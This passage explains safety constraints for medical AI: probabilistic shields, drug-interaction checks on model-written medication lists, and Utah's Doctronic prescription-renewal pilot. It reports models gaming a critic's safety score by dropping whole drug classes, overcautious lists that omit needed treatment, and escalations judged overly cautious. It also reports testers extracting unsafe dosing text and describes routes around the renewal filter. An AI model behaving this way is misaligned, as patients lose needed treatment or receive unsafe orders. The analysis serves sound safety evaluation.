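The 2018 shield permits an action only if it is certain to be safe, so if every treatment carries some small chance of a serious bleed, it permits none. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead set a limit p on the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. They note that a probabilistic shield from 2020 had no formal guarantee and could exceed its limit in practice.

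Their method first calculates β(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. For an unsafe state, β is 1. For any other state,

β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

The usual method for solving this equation starts too low and works upwards, so stopping early would understate the risk. The researchers instead use variants that give an upper bound.

Each state then carries a risk budget. When the policy chooses an action, it also divides the current budget among the possible next states. The average of the new budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current one, and no state may get less than its β. Suppose the budget is 5%, and an action leads to state A with a probability of 90% and to state B with a probability of 10%. The policy could assign 2% to A and 32% to B, because

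0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%

This is allowed if B's lowest achievable risk is 32% or less. If it were 60%, B alone would contribute a 6% risk, and the shield would forbid the action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that policies within the shield keep the total risk at or below p, during both training and use. The limit applies to the risk measured from the start of each run. At p = 5%, about fifty of a thousand training runs could still end in an unsafe state, and a patient who reached state B could face a risk of 32% without breaching the guarantee. The method also requires a finite number of states and known probabilities for everything that affects safety.

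A method from October 2025 removes the need for a model. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, train a network to estimate the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. If the policy's choices would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the network rates as safest. For example, if the policy's choices have an expected cost of 0.8, the safest action has a cost of 0.2 and the budget is 0.5, the shield uses each half the time. (This ignores the discounting of later costs.)

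The guarantee is correspondingly weaker, because cost stays within the budget only on average, and only up to a margin that depends on the network's errors. The researchers present the averaging as an advantage and give an example in which the best policy takes a costly action half the time, while a classic shield would forbid that action. Averaging is reasonable when the cost is fuel or money, but if the cost is an overdose, such a policy would give one to half the patients. Constrained training had the same problem in the sepsis example.

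### From drones to patients

The induction behind the quadrotor's guarantee would also work for a patient if someone could build the safe set. Building it requires a bound on every possible disturbance to the system. The simulated gusts changed the drone's acceleration by at most 0.1 metres per second squared in each direction, about 1% of gravity, and the simulator never exceeded that bound. A new infection disturbs a patient's glucose far more, and widening the bound to include such events shrinks the safe set. In the invented system, raising the largest disturbance from 0.1 to 0.5 shrinks the set from ±1.8 to ±1, and at 0.7 no safe set exists.

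Accurate inputs are also harder to get from a patient than from a drone. A drone can measure its tilt many times a second, but nobody can directly measure how much insulin remains under a patient's skin.

The ranking of the three methods is even less likely to carry over. Random replacement ranked first, but no hospital would give a patient a random dose from the permitted range. A failsafe action chosen in advance is more realistic, but in the table it beat projection with only one of the three algorithms. When training included a penalty, it was slightly ahead with all three. Hovering is also an unusually convenient task, because the drone earns the most reward in the middle of its safe set. An insulin policy has to lower high glucose towards the threshold for dangerously low glucose, so it is more like the navigation task, where penalties helped least.

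The advice about records and penalties is for policies that learn by trying actions with the filter in place. Most medical policies learn from old records, in which no filter intervened. The researchers did not test that kind of training in the benchmark and leave it for future work.

Some medical limits have an exact safe set. For a maximum daily dose, the state is the amount already given today, and the permitted doses are those that keep the total at or below the maximum. Giving no further dose always satisfies the limit, so a permitted action exists at every step and the induction holds without any model of the body. The guarantee covers only the total dose, and it requires the program to count every dose the patient gets.

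## Drug lists written by models: interaction and contraindication tables

A maximum dose limits one drug at a time, but some drugs that are safe alone are dangerous together. This matters for models that propose a patient's whole medication list from the diagnoses, procedures and earlier prescriptions in the hospital record. The constraints on such a list usually come from an interaction table, which gives pairs of drugs that can harm patients in combination, and a contraindication table, which gives drugs that patients with a particular disease should not take.

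Let xᵢ be 1 if drug i is on the list and 0 if it isn't. A ban on combining drugs i and j is then

xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1

and a contraindication sets xᵢ = 0 for every patient with the disease. The permitted set always includes the empty list, so a program can comply by withholding treatment, and neither table has a rule against that.

### A penalty on interactions during training

An influential early approach put the interaction table into training. The model that Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *SafeDrug*, describe gives each drug i a probability oᵢ, and training adds the penalty

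Σ Dᵢⱼ oᵢ oⱼ

where Dᵢⱼ is 1 for a listed pair and 0 otherwise. The penalty is large when the model favours both drugs in a listed pair. The designers also choose a target γ for the interaction rate, the share of drug pairs on a list that appear in the table. At or below the target, training only rewards agreement with the clinicians' prescriptions. Above it, the penalty gains weight as the rate rises.

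The researchers used MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database behind the AI Clinician, and a table of 448 interacting drug pairs. The clinicians' lists had an interaction rate of 8.1%. With a target of 6%, the model's rate was 5.9%. With a target of zero it was still 0.7%, so the penalty did not eliminate all violations, as was also the case with the sepsis policy. The stricter target also shortened the average list from 19.9 drugs to 13.8. Jaccard similarity, the number of drugs two lists share divided by the number of distinct drugs across both, fell from 0.52 to 0.42.

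The model's lists had a lower interaction rate than the clinicians' (5.9% against 8.1%), but probably more interacting pairs, because they were much longer. Twenty drugs form about 190 pairs, and the clinicians' average of 11.4 drugs forms about 60. By this rough calculation, a typical list from the model contained 11 interacting pairs, compared with five on a typical clinician's list. Adding drugs that don't interact with any others on a list lowers its rate without removing any interacting pairs.

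### Why clinicians prescribe listed pairs

Many prescriptions of interacting drugs are deliberate, although some are surely mistakes, as Yang and colleagues suggest they may be. After a heart attack, for example, doctors often give heparin and aspirin together, although both increase bleeding, because another clot would be worse. Some patients also need the pair of drugs from the Philadelphia trial.

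The rate also depends heavily on how researchers build the table. SafeDrug's table came from TWOSIDES, a database of drug pairs linked statistically to reported side effects, and included only 40 types of side effect. *SafeRx-Agent* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same database but counted every pair with any interaction record. It also grouped the drugs differently and selected different patients from MIMIC-III. It reported an interaction rate of 24.6% for the clinicians.

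If good treatment includes some drug pairs listed as interacting, a model with an interaction rate of zero may be leaving patients untreated. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records*, saw this in SEMPA, in which one language model role drafts a medication list and another criticises it. When they removed the critic, the interaction rate fell from 1.7% to zero, but Jaccard similarity to the clinicians' lists fell by 40%. The researchers use the term "harm of omission" for this result, because the drafts had become short, cautious lists that did not cover the patients' diagnoses.

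### How SafeRx-Agent writes and checks a list

SafeRx-Agent uses general language models without further training. It proposes classes of closely related drugs, such as selective beta-blockers, in five steps:

1. A fixed routine matches the patient's diagnosis codes to seven specialist roles, such as cardiovascular medicine, and activates the relevant ones. An eighth role, for supportive care such as pain relief, always takes part.
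2. In each active role, the language model summarises the record and proposes drugs, with help from a database of which drugs treat which diseases.
3. The model merges the proposals and removes drugs with weak support in the record.
4. A program looks up every pair of drugs in the interaction table, and every drug and diagnosis in the contraindication table, and flags the matches.
5. The model reads the flags and the patient's details, then decides which flagged drugs to keep and which to remove.

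Step 4 is as exact as any rule filter, but step 5 depends on the model's judgement. The instructions for step 5 favour keeping a drug the patient took before admission, unless the interaction is severe. When two drugs interact, the instructions favour removing the one that has more interactions overall and is less necessary.

A hard filter would guarantee that no listed pair remains by removing at least one drug from each. SafeRx-Agent keeps a listed pair if the model considers it justified. This is sensible for a pair such as heparin and aspirin, but it gives up the guarantee. The same language model proposes the drugs and judges the flags, so if it underestimates a danger when writing the list, it may do so again when checking the list.

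Wang and colleagues call the process a critic-revision loop, but their algorithm makes only one pass. It removes drugs and never triggers a new proposal.

### Accuracy and violations with and without the check

The researchers tested the system on 901 patients from MIMIC-III and 1,586 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed drugs that the clinicians had prescribed) and recall (the share of prescribed drugs that the model proposed).

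The interaction rate is the number of listed interacting pairs on the model's list divided by the number of possible pairs on the clinicians' list, capped at 100% per patient. Padding a list with harmless drugs therefore no longer lowers the rate. The contraindication rate is calculated similarly, using combinations of drugs and diagnoses. Each cell in the table gives the result without the check, then with it.

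| Patients and model | F1 | Interaction rate | Contraindication rate | Drugs per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, GPT-5.2 | 0.414 → 0.393 | 53.4% → 28.2% | 0.78% → 0.28% | 8.7 → 6.2 |
| MIMIC-IV, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.433 → 0.423 | 91.0% → 79.8% | 0.76% → 0.30% | 15.8 → 14.4 |
| MIMIC-IV, Qwen3-32B | 0.358 → 0.350 | 52.6% → 35.9% | 0.44% → 0.37% | 7.4 → 6.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, Gemma3-27B | 0.388 → 0.372 | 66.8% → 37.0% | 0.86% → 0.30% | 9.7 → 6.8 |
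| MIMIC-IV, clinicians | | 30.1% | 0.43% | 9.2 |
| MIMIC-III, GPT-5.2 | 0.281 → 0.264 | 57.7% → 43.9% | 0.50% → 0% | 4.7 → 3.9 |
| MIMIC-III, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.276 → 0.267 | 96.8% → 93.8% | 0.48% → 0.06% | 12.4 → 10.7 |
| MIMIC-III, Qwen3-32B | 0.251 → 0.227 | 74.0% → 39.3% | 0.90% → 0% | 4.5 → 3.4 |
| MIMIC-III, Gemma3-27B | 0.264 → 0.215 | 81.7% → 36.5% | 0.62% → 0% | 7.3 → 5.4 |
| MIMIC-III, clinicians | | 24.6% | 0.23% | 5.4 |

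The check lowered both violation rates and F1 every time, though the results varied greatly between models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the flagged pairs remained, partly because its lists were so long. A hard filter would have removed every flagged pair, whichever model wrote the list.

The contraindication rates look tiny because they are shares of a large number of possible drug-diagnosis combinations. A patient with 9 drugs and 20 diagnoses has 180 combinations, so even a rate of 0.43% means nearly one contraindicated combination on average.

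Some of the fall in interactions comes from shorter lists. GPT-5.2's average list shrank from 8.7 drugs to 6.2, which cuts the number of pairs by about half. Deleting the same number of drugs at random would have reduced the interaction rate to about 25%, slightly lower than the 28.2% the check achieved. This estimate is rough because it uses average list lengths and ignores the 100% maximum, which can hide improvements in the worst lists. A test against random deletion would show how much the tables and the model's judgement contribute.

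The check did do better than random deletion in another respect, because it removed fewer of the drugs that clinicians had prescribed. With Gemma3-27B on MIMIC-IV, it removed about 2.9 drugs per patient, of which 0.7 (24%) had been prescribed by clinicians. With random deletion, the share would have been 38%.

With Qwen3-32B on MIMIC-IV, recall rose from 32.8% to 34.2% after the check, even though the method's description implies that the check only removes drugs, which cannot raise recall. The two figures may come from separate runs, which could differ because the model's proposals are partly random.

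### When revision runs out

SEMPA, unlike SafeRx-Agent, sends its drafts back for revision. The critic scores each draft on diagnosis coverage, safety, drug mechanisms and reasoning. The loop stops after five rounds, or earlier if at least two rounds are complete and the total score improves by less than 0.15. Neither rule requires the drafting role to resolve the critic's objections, and because the score is a weighted total, better coverage can offset worse safety.

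After the last round, a fixed program removes the lower-ranked drug from interacting pairs until a severity-weighted interaction score is under a ceiling. It also removes any drug that breaks a contraindication rule. This program is the only part of SEMPA that enforces a limit every time. It made little difference on average, as the interaction rate was 1.7% with it and 1.8% without it.

Every patient's list went through all five rounds until Jiang and colleagues used earlier cases to refine the two roles' instructions. The average then fell to 2.4 rounds. In the final test on 100 patients, they examined the 23 lists that agreed least with the clinicians' lists. Six involved conflicting guidelines, for example over sedatives called benzodiazepines in patients with delirium. In these cases, the exchange between the two roles used all the available rounds, and the final lists were ambiguous.

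Extra rounds would not reliably settle such a conflict. Rejection sampling draws each candidate independently, but here the model writes each draft in response to the last criticism, so it can keep removing and restoring the same drug. Calling a clinician would be a better fallback than deleting the drug at the end, which picks one of the two guidelines without giving a reason.

In another eight of the 23 cases, the critic flagged a risk of kidney or liver damage, and the drafting role removed a whole class of drugs when a lower dose might have been enough. The critic did not flag the removal, because it had maximised the critic's safety score.

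A discussion can reach the five-round limit and still produce a drug list close to the clinicians' own. One 71-year-old patient had heart failure, diabetes and an eGFR of 38. The critic flagged metformin, because of the eGFR, and ketorolac, a painkiller that can harm the kidneys. The drafting role replaced both. The discussion used all five rounds, and the final nine drugs included seven of the eight that the clinicians had prescribed.

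### Removing the wrong drug

In an invented example, a patient with a mechanical heart valve takes warfarin to prevent clots and now has knee pain. A model proposes warfarin with a score of 0.7 and the painkiller ibuprofen with a score of 0.8. The interaction table lists the pair because taking both can cause serious bleeding.

| Drug removed | Listed pairs left | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
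| Ibuprofen | 0 | Needs another painkiller, such as paracetamol |
| Warfarin | 0 | A clot could form on the valve and cause a stroke |

Both lists satisfy the table, but only the first is acceptable. A program that deletes the lower-scoring drug would delete the warfarin. A program that deletes the drug with the most interactions would most likely delete it too, because warfarin interacts with so many other drugs.

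SafeRx-Agent's instructions would probably keep the warfarin because the patient was already taking it. Keeping earlier medication could cause harm in a patient who arrives with bleeding caused by warfarin and ibuprofen together. Both drugs would count as earlier medication, so the model would tend to keep both unless it detected the danger.

A more dependable remedy is to add a rule that patients with a mechanical valve must have warfarin, so x_warfarin = 1. The interaction rule then forces x_ibuprofen = 0, so the program removes ibuprofen and keeps warfarin. If two required drugs interact, no list satisfies all the rules, and the program should call a clinician.

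Deleting drugs one pair at a time can also remove more useful drugs than necessary when interacting pairs overlap. Suppose drug A has a score of 0.9 and interacts with B and C, which score 0.8 each. Deleting the lower-scoring drug from each pair removes both B and C and leaves a total score of 0.9. Choosing the whole list at once would remove A and keep B and C, for a total of 1.6.

Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Scores to Safe Sets*, measured this effect on MIMIC-III, using fixed drug scores from an existing model. They compared pair-by-pair deletion, followed by refilling the list, with an exact solver for the problem

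maximise Σ sᵢxᵢ subject to Σ xᵢ = K and at most B listed pairs

where sᵢ is the score of drug i and K is the required number of drugs. Both methods had the same K and B for each patient. The lists averaged 27 drugs, and at the main study's strictest setting, B allowed about 28 listed pairs on a list of that length.

At that setting, pair-by-pair deletion removed an average of 2.04 drugs that the clinicians had prescribed and 1.83 that they hadn't. The exact solver removed 1.36 and 2.05, respectively. Its Jaccard similarity was 0.403, compared with 0.379 for pair-by-pair deletion and 0.396 for the best step-by-step method, so the gain over a good step-by-step method is small. The exact solver maximises the model's scores, not the patient's health, so it too would delete the warfarin in the invented example.

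### What the tables miss

A table can only flag the pairs it contains. SafeRx-Agent counts any pair missing from the table as safe, so Wang and colleagues describe their violation rates as lower bounds.

They built the contraindication table from American drug labels, discarding 193,958 records without a standard drug code, 27,769 without a contraindications section, and 11,152 that matched more than one code. The finished table covers 400 of the 840 drug classes at the level they used. Drugs from the other 440 classes pass the contraindication check whatever the patient's illness.

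A drug can go unchecked when name matching fails. Hospital records identify products by package codes, which a program must translate into the names or classes in the table. The program in *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) drops any drug whose code it can't translate. This is tolerable in research, but in a hospital an unrecognised drug should go to a pharmacist.

Grouping drugs into classes creates false alarms because one interacting drug can cause its whole class to be flagged. When Wang and colleagues merged their classes into broader ones, the measured interaction rate for clinicians' prescriptions in MIMIC-IV rose from 30.1% to 64.0%, although the prescriptions were the same. Their narrower classes probably overstate the risk too, though by less.

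Contraindication checks also miss unrecorded illnesses, like the kidney failure in the insulin example. SafeRx-Agent uses diagnoses, procedures and medication but not laboratory results, so it couldn't apply the metformin limit directly even if the table contained it. SEMPA does use them.

Most of these tables don't distinguish fatal interactions from minor ones. SafeRx-Agent's second version of the interaction rate weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, which doesn't show how dangerous the interaction is. The model is instructed to consider severity, but the flags it receives don't include a severity grade, so it has to rely on its own knowledge. SEMPA does weight interactions by severity, but it applies the same ceiling to frail and robust patients.

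Studies prepare their data differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *RES-MR* (2026), for instance, takes its interactions from DrugBank, a drug reference database, and keeps the full range of medications. It warns that its results are not directly comparable with those of studies that made different choices.

### Dosing errors by general language models

SafeRx-Agent's lists contain no doses, so a drug can pass both the interaction and contraindication tables and still harm the patient if someone gives ten times the right dose. General language models suggest doses when asked, and recent tests have found dangerous mistakes in their suggestions.

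In October 2026 Doximity, a clinical AI company, released research in which popular general models got medication doses wrong, in some cases dangerously. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company's new dose verification tool did better. Doximity sells a competing dose checker, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports similar problems in OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, including a dangerously high dose and misread research. A maximum-dose rule could catch the high dose, but not a misreading that led to an ordinary dose of the wrong drug.

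Even a dose rule can be too simple. *Don't stop the heart*, a study of language models and potassium dosing, notes that small dosing errors can cause lethal heart rhythms. An earlier benchmark tested whether AI agents could dose potassium correctly by a single rule, but according to the study, such a rule is inadequate for real patients, whose cases are more complex.

Many harmful errors involve no forbidden action. Fortune (2026) describes a study by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network, who ran 1,100 real clinical cases through several AI systems and collected about 13,000 physician annotations. Omissions made up 76.6% of the harmful errors. The study covers medical advice in general, and OpenEvidence disputes its method, particularly the top score for Doximity's assistant. But if drug lists follow the same pattern, interaction and contraindication tables can prevent at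 most a quarter of the harmful errors, and each necessary drug that a check removes adds another omission.

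## Utah's prescription renewals: a fixed rule list around a language model

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask a language model to renew a prescription. The system, from a company called Doctronic, may renew a drug only if a clinician has already prescribed it and it is on a fixed list of about 190 drugs. The models in the drug-list studies could propose almost any medication, but no patient took what they proposed.

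Renewals are a sensible place to try this approach, because failing to renew a necessary drug can also harm the patient. Mello (2026) points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many patients can't easily reach or afford a doctor, and that many long-term prescriptions change little over the years.

Normally only a licensed prescriber can renew a prescription. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the state will not enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic for these renewals. In return, the company must follow the protocol in Schedule B and renew only the drugs in Schedule C. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to 12 more. Federal law is a further obstacle, but the FDA has signalled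 that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the list leaves out

The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a treatment plan. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes four exclusions from the list: controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people may misuse them), injectables, drugs that need routine laboratory tests, and short courses of antibiotics.

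The laboratory exclusion does not keep out every drug that needs lab tests. Schedule C includes metformin, which requires a yearly kidney test, levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test, and spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

The list also names drugs without their form or strength. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* gives two brand names for the hormone medroxyprogesterone: Provera, a tablet, and Depo-Provera, an injection. A check that compared only generic names would let the injection through, even though injectables are excluded. The list also includes ketorolac, although its US label limits treatment to five days and the shortest renewal is 30 days. Other checks may well stop such requests.

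### One request from start to finish

Suppose a 58-year-old with type 2 diabetes has taken metformin for years and has run out. Schedule B sets out what happens next.

1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside identity service confirms who they are.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and instructions, and matches the name to the account. If it can't, the request ends with an email address for technical support.
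3. The software queries Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The language model interviews the patient about why they take metformin, how well it works, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
5. The system applies clinical guidelines to the answers, then either approves the renewal or sends the case to a physician.
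6. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label that identifies it as AI-generated. The pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic physician.

According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the software also uses First Data Bank, a commercial drug database, to screen for drug interactions, allergies and contraindications. The patient can ask for a human physician at any point.

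Three conditions trigger escalation automatically: clinical complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", conflicting information, and signs that the drug may be causing complications. Schedule B gives no values for the thresholds, so nobody outside the company can check them.

Physician review shrinks as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
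| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In Fortune (2026), the company's founders described the phases differently from the agreement, with 250 reviewed renewals for each category of medication, followed by a 10% sample. The agreement's 250 patients across 192 drugs average 1.3 patients per drug, so some of the less common drugs could easily reach Phase Two before a physician has checked any of their renewals.

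The first two phases also include few patients for detecting rare harm. If none of the 1,250 patients had a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. In Phase Three, a bad renewal has at least a 90% chance of never being reviewed by a physician, and any review may come after the patient has taken the drug.

### What code can guarantee around a model

The list gives a hard guarantee if it is enforced by ordinary code between the model and the pharmacy. That code would send an order only if the drug is on the list, the drug and dose match the existing prescription, and the supply is for 30, 60 or 90 days. An order for oxycodone could then not go through this system, whatever the model writes. If the code also copies the dose from the pharmacy record, the model cannot introduce the dosing errors that general models make.

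The agreement forbids renewals of unlisted drugs but doesn't specify where the check runs. If the list is only part of the model's instructions, it is a soft constraint, because a language model can fail to follow them. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances, an assurance that doesn't cover every unlisted drug.

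Even a perfect list doesn't settle the main question of whether this patient should continue this drug. The answer depends largely on what the patient tells the model. Suppose a rule sends anyone on the blood thinner apixaban to a physician if they report unusual bruising, and a patient writes, "A few bruises, but I've been moving house." The model must classify that reply as a yes or a no before code can enforce the rule.

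Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of patients with a warning sign mention it, and the model records 95% of those mentions correctly. The rule then catches 76% of the patients it is meant for, even though the code never fails. A form with tick boxes would remove the model's recording errors, but some patients would still not report their warning signs.

Some facts can't be learned from an interview. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic's system cannot.

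### Where the 99.2% comes from

Doctronic has said its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The figure comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, and Doctronic attached the study to its proposal to the state. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) dates the study to July 2025 and reports that the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

In the study, the software's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis agreed in only 81%. The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases and the treatment plans in four. This gap could arise because many minor illnesses call for the same treatment, but the researchers may also have counted loosely similar plans as agreement.

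The study is also weak evidence about renewals for other reasons. Both founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote it. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a long-term drug still suits a patient whose kidney function, blood pressure or other medicines may have changed. Agreement also doesn't show that the software is right, because the clinician can make the same mistake. The pilot has since produced a lower and more relevant figure.

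### Unsafe text and the routes around the filter

Outside testers have got the company's chatbot to produce unsafe dosing text. The reply is that text can't authorise a prescription. Even if the chatbot writes that a patient should take three times the usual dose, the order still has to match a listed drug and an existing prescription. In its update, the state acknowledges that an outside report found weaknesses under adversarial use, and concludes that the guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users".

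This reply is a good one for renewals that the software issues by itself, provided the checks are in code. It doesn't cover what a person might do with the model's text. When the software escalates a case, a physician takes over, and the summary note of the conversation can contain a false dose or a false history. The physician's own prescription doesn't have to be a renewal or come from the list, so the filter doesn't stop a prescription based on an error in the note.

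A physician would probably question an absurd dose, so a plausible wrong one is more worrying, particularly if the note presents it as the patient's current treatment. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned the state's medical board about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Even without an attacker, a model can put the same error in the note by misunderstanding an honest patient.

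Ordinary code could fix some of this. It could fill in the drug and dose from the pharmacy record instead of the model's text, and mark any statement that comes only from the conversation. It could also run the usual dose and interaction checks on whatever the physician then prescribes.

A patient whose answers lead to an escalation could also start again and leave out the symptom that caused it. The identity check is meant to stop people from seeking several renewals through several accounts, but Schedule B has no rule about a second attempt from the same account. As with redrawing against a learned check, each new attempt is another chance for an error to get through. Carrying the patient's earlier answers into the new attempt would mostly fix this.

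### The medical board's objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Board members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, to adjust doses and look for side effects, contraindications and new drug interactions. Without that assessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

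State officials refused the next day. Their letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the request. The officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the software assesses every patient and escalates difficult cases, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that they could change or cancel the pilot, and invited the board to examine the data with them.

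Physician approval is a strong argument against immediate suspension, but it does little to address the board's broader objection, because the pilot is designed to remove that approval. The American College of Physicians focused on the later stage, when renewals would be autonomous, and urged the board to oppose them until independent evidence shows that they are safe. It argued that agreement rates alone can't show this.

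The board's case also has a weakness, because it compares the software with a careful doctor. In practice, according to the state's May memorandum, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. If that is the usual alternative, a system that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement even though it misses things a good doctor would catch.

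### Rules that need missing information

The dispute then moved to health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not the laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, diagnoses or hospital notes in a full electronic record. For the patient who wants metformin, the software may have no eGFR to compare with the limit of 30, so the designers must decide whether it should renew the prescription, refuse it or ask a clinician when the value is missing.

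If Utah's patients resembled the Thai metformin patients whom Traiwanatham and colleagues studied, 1,000 renewals without a kidney test would include between 6 and 37 that the rule forbids, depending on which equation is used to calculate eGFR.

The memorandum considers three options:

- **Option A** allows an AI-generated renewal only if the software can retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or the patient agrees to a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
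- **Option B** requires Doctronic to recommend one or the other, but a patient can decline both and give a reason.
- **Option C** changes nothing.

The Office recommends B. Its main concern about A is over-blocking. The memorandum cites one estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the pilot might help these people most. It also says that pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. Requiring a full record from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a higher standard than several existing routes to a refill.

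The memorandum acknowledges the limits of this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Old records are also most useful in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles.

Its other argument for B is less convincing. The Office reasons that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a record matters most, so requiring one would add little safety. Yet the memorandum itself gives metformin as a drug for which kidney results matter, and goes on to propose new conditions for riskier drugs that remain on the list:

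| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for heart rhythm | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, against clots | Ask about bleeding, neurological signs, new interacting drugs and procedures, with any "yes" going to a physician; require current laboratory values; physician visit at about day 90, then reviews twice a year |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | No autonomous renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
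| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

For the anti-clotting drugs, this is stricter than Option A because a missing laboratory value blocks the renewal. Blocking is right when the hazard is a serious bleed, and the same rule could reasonably apply to metformin.

The table also has gaps. Ticagrelor, another clot-preventing drug on the list, can also cause serious bleeding, but the proposed screening omits it. The blood-test conditions don't cover furosemide and torsemide, which can disturb the body's salts as chlorthalidone does. Rules that name individual drugs are easy to enforce, but they can easily leave out a relevant drug. An undated copy of Doctronic's list includes flecainide, so the proposed removal may not have taken effect when the company published the list.

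The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

### Results from the pilot

About three months after launch, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with supervising clinicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate.

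In May the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as a need for new laboratory work. When the first physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician looked at the case. The results, converted to a rate per 1,000 requests, are as follows.

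| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with renewal | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation overly cautious | 87 |

These figures give a rough estimate of coverage. By the first physician's judgment, 258 requests needed more than a renewal, and the software escalated 193 of them, or 75%. If we count only the requests that both physicians objected to, coverage rises to 90%. By either standard, the software held up 11% to 12% of the requests it could have approved.

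The 90% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. That review could only turn disagreements into agreements. Some of the 655 cases that the first physician accepted might have failed a second review too.

A larger problem is that physicians judged the renewals on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug, or the model left out a relevant question, the physician could make the same mistake as the software. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the state has started an independent review.

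The fallback for escalated patients was a video appointment with a clinician, according to Human Progress. This is much safer than refusing outright, because a patient who is escalated unnecessarily loses time but not necessarily the drug. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Unless the software also gets better at identifying requests that need a physician, approving more would mean escalating fewer of them.

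Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in Phase One, with a physician reviewing every renewal, and the Office had formed a joint working group with the medical board. Doctronic's website nevertheless describes its system as the only AI in the country with authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which the agreement allows only in later phases. The company also hopes to add injectables, including some diabetes drugs, once it has shown that the system is safe. Mello has warned about such "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than the original received. Any guarantee based on a list holds only until the list changes, and the Office's director can amend Doctronic's protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division.

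### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah approved Nolla Health's app to start acne treatment in adults, rather than only continue existing treatment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the app offers only topical treatments, excludes severe acne, and uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from treatment pathways that the company has approved in advance.

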